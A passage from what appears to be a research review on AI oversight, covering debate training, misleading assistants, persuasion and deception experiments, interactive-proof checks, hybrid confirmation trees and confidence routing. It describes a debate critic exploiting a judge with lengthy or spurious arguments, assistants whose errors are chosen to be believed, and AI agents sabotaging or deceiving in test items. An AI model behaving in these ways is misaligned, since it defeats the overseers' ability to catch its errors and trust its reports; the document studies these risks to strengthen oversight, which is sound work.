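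When the researchers made the judge even weaker, giving the solver an extra round to answer the criticism helped. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals, but they tested models whose training was already finished, so the models could not adapt to the judge. A rebuttal may be more useful when the critic is also learning what the judge will accept.

Debate training also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic's messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solutions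 became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

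## Misleading assistants: which gains survive

Most of the gains in earlier experiments came from assistants whose errors were accidental, randomly assigned or fairly easy to spot. These gains are weak evidence about a misleading assistant, whose errors are the ones people believe. The gains most likely to survive depend on checks that the overseer can choose and carry out without trusting the assistant.

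### The hard case

Errors are hardest for an overseer to catch when they are plausible, too rare to damage the assistant's reputation, and concentrated where the overseer already tends to make mistakes.

Suppose an overseer judging whether 100 outputs are accurate would get 80 right alone, while an assistant gets 95 right. If the assistant's five errors fall at random, the overseer alone would have judged about four of those outputs correctly. The two then disagree on about 23 outputs, and an overseer who investigates every disagreement will find the assistant wrong in about four of them. If all five errors fall among the 20 outputs that the overseer also gets wrong, the two disagree on only 15, and the assistant is right on all of them, so investigating disagreements would catch none of its errors and would make it seem to have none.

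The usual measures would miss this too. Over-reliance counts only errors that people wouldn't have made alone, so here it is zero, and the overseer can improve from 80% to 95% accuracy by accepting all the advice. But the overseer still makes all five errors, and is probably more confident about them than before and less likely to ask anyone else.

### Intent and effect

An assistant can become misleading without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and evaluators notice 80 of the errors. If training removes exactly those 80, the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, while the share of its errors that evaluators catch falls from 80% to zero.

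So far the evaluators are no worse off, because they missed the same 20 errors before. Harm occurs if training also makes the model produce more errors like those 20, because they earn as much reward as right answers. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training language models on human feedback made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers.

People can even rate a misleading assistant above an honest one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracy theories.

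People are also poor at telling deception from error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants talked with an assistant instructed to defend wrong answers. Afterwards they thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

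Whether an assistant misleads by mistake or on purpose makes no difference to an overseer judging a single claim, but it matters for choosing a remedy. A more knowledgeable model would make fewer honest mistakes, but it might be even better at finding errors that people believe. An assistant that intends to deceive may also behave differently on test questions than on real ones.

### The argument from past gains

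The case for relying on AI assistance in future oversight often rests on an argument like this:

1. People judged better with AI assistance than without it.
2. The assistants were flawed.
3. So AI assistance works even when the assistant is flawed.
4. So it will work even when the assistant is misleading.

The opening premise holds for only some kinds of help. For example, critiques helped OpenAI's raters find flaws in summaries, but GPT-4's lists of things to check didn't help people research its answers. Nobody disputes that the assistants were flawed. The inference in step 3 is sound only for the kinds of flaws those assistants had, and usually only on average, because people tended to do worse on the items where the assistant was wrong.

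The last step fails if the earlier flaws were random or easy to spot. Random errors sometimes cancel a person's own errors or contradict something the person knows, and people can discard obvious errors. An assistant whose errors are selected to be believed offers neither advantage, so good results with randomly or obviously flawed assistants don't carry over to it.

Many experiments used flaws of the easier kinds. The biased forecasting assistant chose extreme numbers, and the simulated nutrition assistant overlooked an ingredient visible in the picture. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which tested AI advice on insulin doses, went further. It created faulty explanations by randomly shuffling how much each feature of a case had supposedly contributed to the recommended dose. Experts then checked that none of the results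 matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. This is a reasonable way to test whether doctors believe anything an AI displays, but it removes the faulty explanations most likely to fool a careful doctor.

### Planted errors that experts could check

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating, marked how much they agreed, and could revise their own. The researchers warned them to verify the AI's ratings and not copy them, but didn't mention having changed some scores by at least two points.

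The experts clearly disagreed with the AI 44% of the time on the 26 planted errors in the analysis, compared with 10% of the time on scores that were about right. In a random pairing of a planted error with a correct score, the experts agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those two points off to 55% of those four points off.

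The experts rarely followed the planted errors, even when they failed to reject them. They revised only 21% of their ratings on these items, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score, so the errors misled them in fewer than 4% of cases. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of that improvement may have come from rating them again. The person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10 points, when measured against references based only on the experts' own first ratings.

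This is encouraging evidence about experts who answer first and then see an occasional obvious error. But Dong and colleagues excluded eight of the 34 changes they had made, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Although they needed these exclusions to know which scores were wrong, a misleading assistant would tend to make errors of the kind they excluded.

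One of the videos contained such an error by accident. Its narrator placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, although it happens earlier. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI caught the mistake. If it had praised the explanation instead, none of the experts would have had a reason to object.

### Explanations for false answers

Giving reasons for a wrong answer can make it more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an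 explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model much weaker than current ones.

Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and explanations added another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations made that effect stronger too. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

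Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is less telling than it sounds, because people who are already roughly right don't need to change their ratings much when an honest explanation confirms their view. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

Bad logic weakened the deception. When an explanation wouldn't have supported its verdict even if it were true, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when the explanation was logically valid. An overseer can sometimes catch this kind of flaw without knowing the subject. But evaluators can also notice and penalize it, so training on their approval would tend to remove it.

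### Being right often enough to be believed

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions with right answers. The team included Schoenegger, who co-led the biased forecasting experiment. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with rewards for accuracy, either alone or while chatting with a partner. The partner, either a person paid to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and a somewhat different set of questions. Participants knew their partner might not be helpful.

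| Partner | Accuracy alone | Partner argued for right answer | Partner argued for wrong answer | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

At these rates, a Claude that lied on four questions out of ten would still raise average accuracy by about 1 point (0.6 × 12.2 − 0.4 × 15.1), and one that lied on one in ten would raise it by more than 9 points. If people respond differently to an assistant that rarely lies, they probably trust it more. The weak claim, that flawed advice helps on average, can therefore hold for an assistant that deliberately deceives people, so average accuracy is a poor test of whether an assistant is safe to rely on.

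People learned to resist Claude somewhat. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers didn't fall significantly. After an exchange in which they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

Jones and colleagues found no such learning unless people received the correct answers. They gave students 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then had each student discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. The table shows how often students switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth discussion.

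| Fifth question | Correct answers shown after each discussion | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

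When participants weren't shown the correct answers, four wrong arguments in a row had no detectable effect on how persuasive the assistant was. Students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, but this didn't change what they did. The two studies' results probably differ because Liu's participants could answer 70% of their questions alone and so could recognize some of the false arguments. The students were right only about half the time, so they had less knowledge to check the arguments against. In either study, an overseer would learn nothing from errors that matched their own.

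Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but it also made the reliable assistant's first misleading answer more persuasive. Students who had seen that assistant be right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, despite being about 95% confident in it. Students who never learned that it had been right did so 38% of the time. Although a good record is normally a reason for trust, it doesn't protect people from an assistant whose rare errors fall on the items that matter.

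Students were also more likely to adopt the assistant's wrong answer after discussing it. In the experiment with confidently held answers, they adopted it 42% of the time after a discussion and 17% of the time after a one-line message stating the answer. Similarly, Danry and colleagues found that explanations add to the effect of a wrong verdict.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Persuasion is much weaker when the subject only comes up in passing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard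 deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring for oversight, because an overseer consults the assistant about the item they have to judge and reads its argument attentively. That is closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of passing remarks. The researchers also measured a political opinion, which may be harder to change than a judgment about unfamiliar code.

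*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that people are less persuaded when they are warned that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. In one condition, participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation. But an assistant that became misleading through training has no such instructions to disclose, and its developers may not know which of its answers need a warning.

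### Biased models in hospitals

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. The participants saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. After two cases without AI, they judged three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

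Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. If a single model had the first effect for some patients and the second for the rest, it would have to be sound for about 80% of patients to leave average accuracy unchanged.

Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. Accuracy in this group still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference from the group without heatmaps could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a benefit of up to about 7 points.

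These explanations showed the flaw openly, which a misleading assistant's explanations would not do. The clinicians apparently didn't recognize it, and Jabbour points out that an explanation is useful only to someone who understands it. A high pneumonia score is also plausible for an 85-year-old, so many clinicians may have seen no reason to look closely.

Later work has found little benefit from such images even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the relevant parts of the scan brought accuracy to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain.

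### What each mechanism needs from the assistant

The ways in which flawed advice can help don't all depend on the assistant to the same degree.

| Mechanism | What it needs from the assistant | What remains if the errors are selected |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Errors that don't run in the same direction as the overseer's | Nothing dependable |
| Anchoring | A number in a sensible range | Fewer wild guesses by people with little idea of the answer |
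| Second look | Disagreement where the overseer is wrong | Second looks that take place whatever the advice is |
| Decomposition | A complete list of parts | Parts the overseer can settle from other sources |
| Evidence | A fair selection | Facts the overseer can confirm, and anything they find alone |
| Critique | Mention of the serious flaws | Any reported flaw that a test confirms |
| Debate | An opponent that recognizes the error and gains by exposing it | Much of the benefit if the opponent is independent, little if it shares the error |

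Misleading assistants reduce the gains from averaging the most. According to the error formula, advice can be useless at any weight when it shares the person's errors, and selection tends to produce shared errors. If someone's estimates are 20 units too high and they give a weight of 0.27 to advice that is 40 units too high, their final estimates are about 25 units too high. The gains from anchoring survive only slightly better. A believable number may still prevent wild guesses, but it pulls better-informed people away from the truth.

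Disagreement prompts an overseer to look again, but an assistant that makes the same mistakes as the overseer won't disagree about them. The overseer can still review some items again regardless of what the assistant said. Any benefit of that review doesn't come from the assistant, though, and second guesses based on the same knowledge usually add little.

When an assistant breaks a question into steps or supplies evidence, it can mislead by leaving out the decisive fact, even if every step is correct and every quotation genuine. It may also supply more material than an overseer has time to check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders mainly to supplying more information faster.

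Checking individual facts should still help. Costello and colleagues found that instructing the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Much of its persuasive power therefore seems to have come from false statements, which an overseer with independent sources could catch.

A critique is the most robust of these when it names a specific, testable flaw, because if a test confirms the flaw, it is real whatever the critic's motives or training. The critic's silence is some evidence that the work is sound if the critic misses flaws by accident, but almost none if it leaves out the ones the overseer wouldn't find. A misleading critic can therefore still help an overseer reject bad work, but it gives them little reason to approve anything.

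Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a lie. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth when a single model argued unopposed, but a later correction did reverse the effect of the false arguments. An opponent in a debate could supply that correction, provided it has the correct information and doesn't share the first AI's blind spots, as two copies of the same model may well do.

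### Checks with a known chance of catching a false claim

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a person can rely on a claim without trusting the AI that makes it. It borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The central condition is that a check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known maximum chance of passing it, however the AI answers. Explanations and clarifications can help the person decide what to ask next, but they don't count towards accepting the claim.

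Before the review starts, the person sets an evidence threshold and a limit on the number of rounds. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim if the evidence reaches the threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out. Because the AI's answers could steer the person towards harmless questions, each round must include a check chosen with a probability fixed in advance, such as one drawn at random from a complete list. Under these conditions, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a level the person has chosen, whatever strategy the AI uses.

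The paper's example is an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and compares them with fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks 20 of 100 requirements, checking 13 at random will find a conflict more than 95% of the time. If it breaks only one, the organizer has to check 95 for a 95% chance of finding it. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, so random checks save almost no work.

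They save far more on tasks where a single error affects almost every check. Freivalds' check tests a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. Even if only one entry is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five tests at most 1 time in 32. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, offer a stronger guarantee, as long as the formal statement means what the person thinks it means.

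Human mistakes can lead the method to accept a false claim or reject a true one. A person may pass a check that should fail, so the guarantee has to allow for how often that happens. More checks also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. If the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly 97% of the time in each round, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after 13 rounds is only about 67% (0.97¹³). The paper argues that small checks can still be better than one large one, because a person with limited time and attention makes fewer mistakes on them.

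The paper's own tests were simulations in which one language model checked another, with no human participants. The answers the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The checker did reject most of the wrong answers that the other model was instructed to defend.

The theory assumes that the strength of each check is known, so anyone applying it has to establish that strength. This is possible for schedules, matrix products and formal proofs because someone has already defined exactly what would make a claim false. Nobody has a complete definition of that kind for claims about whether an AI agent's plan is safe or whether a model is being deceptive. An overseer can still investigate such claims, but can't put a limit on the chance that a false one will pass.

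## Combining human and AI judgments without showing the advice

Averaging works best when two judges make different mistakes, but people who see an AI's answer tend to repeat its mistakes. An alternative is to have the person judge without seeing the AI's answer, then combine the two answers with a fixed rule. In a range of tasks, this has been more accurate than showing people the advice. But it can let through more of the AI's errors, and it often does worse than the AI alone.

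Keeping the judgments separate also prevents people from counting the same evidence twice when they combine the AI's advice with their own judgment. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same scan, the AI's agreement adds less than a second opinion based on other evidence would. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who treat such overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with an AI's help than without it.

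### How people do with advice on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting input from an AI, so the results mostly show what happens when people see advice. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

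The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the studies used the same display for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, advice will be least useful to people overseeing AI systems that outperform them.

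In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the pattern has now appeared in two largely separate sets of studies.

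In the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments. The advice to "use whichever is better" is practical only for someone who knows which is better, and an overseer may not know this for a new kind of output that nobody has checked.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare advice with a simple rule for combining separate judgments, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

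1. A person and an AI each answer the question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers independently, and that answer is final.

Suppose each person is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the AI is right on 80%. The table shows what happens on 100 questions if everyone's errors are independent, and what happens if people miss every question the AI misses, plus some others that vary from person to person.

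| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | People share all the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 56 | 70 |
| First person and AI both wrong | 6 | 20 |
| First person and AI disagree | 38 | 10 |
| Disagreements the second person settles correctly | 26.6 | 8.75 |
| Final answers right | 82.6 | 78.75 |

With independent errors, the tree beats both the people and the AI. With shared errors, it does slightly worse than the AI alone.

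This is because the final answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with it. If errors are independent, both people are right on 49% of the AI's 20 mistakes, which corrects 9.8 of them. Both are wrong on 9% of the AI's 80 right answers, which spoils 7.2, leaving a net gain of 2.6 right answers. The gain disappears once the AI is more than about 84% accurate, unless the people improve too. If people share all the AI's errors, the tree corrects none of them and still spoils 1.25 right answers. A misleading assistant would tend to make people share its errors.

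### How the tree compares with advice

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They applied the tree afterwards to recorded judgments from people who had worked without advice, trying every possible pair, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice.

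The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the advice went to only one person, so some of the gain may have come from the extra judgment.

The next table puts the results in the terms of the net-gain formula. The figures for advice come from subtracting the published differences.

| Method | Gain where AI is right | Loss where AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
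|---|---|---|---|
| Showing one person the advice | 5.5 | 5.3 | 49% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 15.9 | 17.2 | 52% |

Compared with showing advice, the tree roughly tripled both the gain and the loss. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The tree keeps people's judgments independent, but it lets through more of the AI's errors than advice does, and it is further from meeting the strong claim.

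The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements. When the AI was right and people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time after seeing it, while a second person working independently chose that answer 71% of the time. Questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. When the AI was wrong, the second person gave the right answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time.

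Much of the tree's advantage therefore came from making up for under-reliance. Most of the AIs in these datasets were older classifiers that gave a label or a probability. People may follow chatbots much more readily. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot adopted about 80% of its wrong answers. With an assistant that persuasive, fewer errors might get through if the human and the AI judged separately than if the human saw the AI's advice.

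A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the method with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The method was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, so it is a good way to use an AI where people already vote. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

### Routing by confidence

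Routing, the method Jain and colleagues used with their fact-checking assistant, takes less human work because people judge only the questions where the AI's confidence is below a cut-off. Developers usually set the cut-off using questions with known answers.

Routing questions from the AI to people can improve on the AI alone only if people do better than the AI on the questions they receive. A low confidence score doesn't guarantee this, because a question that is hard for the AI may be even harder for a person. What people are told about the AI also affects how well they do. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people averaged 57.8% when they saw the model's prediction and 60.2% when they didn't.

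Even knowing that an AI has withheld a prediction can affect people's judgment. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld predictions likely to mislead them. This partly prevented the harm from inaccurate predictions. But clinicians who knew that a prediction had been withheld made more false-negative errors, perhaps because they took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

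### A test on AI safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested both assistance and routing in their October 2026 study. They reviewed more than forty sets of questions and kept eight that had reliable answers and on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected many of the others because current models already did too well on them. The study therefore probably overstates how much people can add to AI judgments on oversight tasks in general.

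The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments. Each question received three judgments with no help, three with candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, and three with subtasks from Gemini. The table covers the 3,163 questions the researchers set aside for testing. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical perfect router that picks the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided raters gave it.

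| Task | Unaided people | Sonnet alone | People with Sonnet's candidates | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark answers about a culture true or false | 71.0% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Decide whether a household robot should refuse a task | 84.7% | 78.3% | 82.6% | 88.3% |
| Pick the AI reply that a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 70.4% |
| Decide whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 42.0% | 61.5% |
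| Answer factual questions that need a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 53.3% | 91.2% |
| Solve reasoning problems | 39.9% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 60.5% |
| Spot sabotage by an AI agent | about 61% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge when law or medicine treats groups differently | 37.9% | 84.5% | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| All | 64.6% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 79.1% |

People and AI made different mistakes. Across all 3,957 questions, unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight tasks, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. On the simpler household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

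In practice, no router could match the perfect router's score, because some of the human corrections were probably lucky guesses. Flipping a coin on two-choice questions would also correct half of the AI's errors, and no router could predict which guesses would be right.

The real routers gained very little. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, adjustment and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The simplest rule, taking the answer with higher confidence, did a little better across all the test questions. With Sonnet and unaided people, it scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

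The confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For people, agreement among the three raters was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time.

Routing also failed on the household, deception and sabotage tasks, where an overseer would need it most. About 59% of the useful human corrections on these tasks were missed by all three routers, including two that chose who should answer based on the question's content. On the other five tasks, the figure was 3% to 4%. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. The rule treated this as complete confidence and kept Sonnet's answer even when all three people disagreed with it, which lost 39 corrections.

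### Right answers that people gave up

Raters saw the candidate answers in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage them from simply accepting the model's top answer, but this didn't work well. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the task about users' preferences. The largest drop was on factual questions, probably because the version of Sonnet that wrote the candidates couldn't search the web.

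Shi and colleagues describe several questions on which help misled raters. They chose them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each problem is.

- **The insider tip.** An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips as information it had used. All three unaided raters correctly said the report wasn't deceptive. Sonnet offered a case for each answer, including an argument that the report obscured the real reason for the trade. All three raters who saw these said it was deceptive, although their average confidence was only 42%, compared with 67% for the unaided raters.
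- **The user's gender.** A user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group, and an AI chose one that assumed the user was male. Asked directly, it then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognized this as deceptive. Sonnet's favourite answer was that the AI had told the truth, and two of the three raters who saw the candidates agreed.
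- **The streaming question.** Raters had to say which of two replies a user had preferred in a conversation about streaming and art. Unaided raters all chose the right one. Gemini's subtasks asked questions such as which reply was more empathetic, with answers already filled in that favoured the other reply, and all three raters followed them. The steps looked like a careful analysis but mostly restated Gemini's own preference.

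The insider-tip question also shows how assistance can undermine routing. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the question to a person. An unaided person would have corrected Sonnet's mistake, but a person who had seen its candidates would have repeated it.

This happened more widely. Routers used the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of questions, so most of the benefit of assistance on items the AI got right disappeared after routing, while the harm on items it got wrong remained. On those items, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate with people who saw Sonnet's candidates than with unaided people. With Gemini's subtasks, it was 1.7 points less accurate, which could be chance. Someone who plans to combine human and AI answers therefore has good reason not to show people the AI's answer first.

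### When showing the advice is better

Separate judgments add little when people have no basis for a view. In the hotel-review dataset that Berger and colleagues used, unaided people were right 51% of the time, so the second person in the tree did little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict and its accuracy did about 6 points better than the tree, but they would have done better by copying the AI. Similarly, Sonnet's candidates raised people's accuracy on the questions about law and medicine from 37.9% to 69.0%, but Sonnet alone scored 84.5%.

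Advice can also contain evidence that people can check, such as a specific bug report, but a vote leaves that evidence out. In the tree, nobody passes on what they found, so a person who has proof that the AI is wrong loses the vote if the second person misses the problem and sides with the AI.

Routing has a different weakness, which is that it relies on the AI's own confidence to decide what people see. Wrong answers given with high confidence never reach a reviewer, whether the AI is mistaken or trying to avoid scrutiny. Sending reviewers a random sample of the confident answers would help, but only with errors that people can recognize.

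People can also record their own judgment before seeing the advice, an order that Shi and colleagues suggest testing. Answering first has given people only weak protection against wrong advice, but the recorded answer remains useful even if the person later abandons it. An overseer could compare it with the AI's answer and send any disagreement to someone who hasn't seen either.
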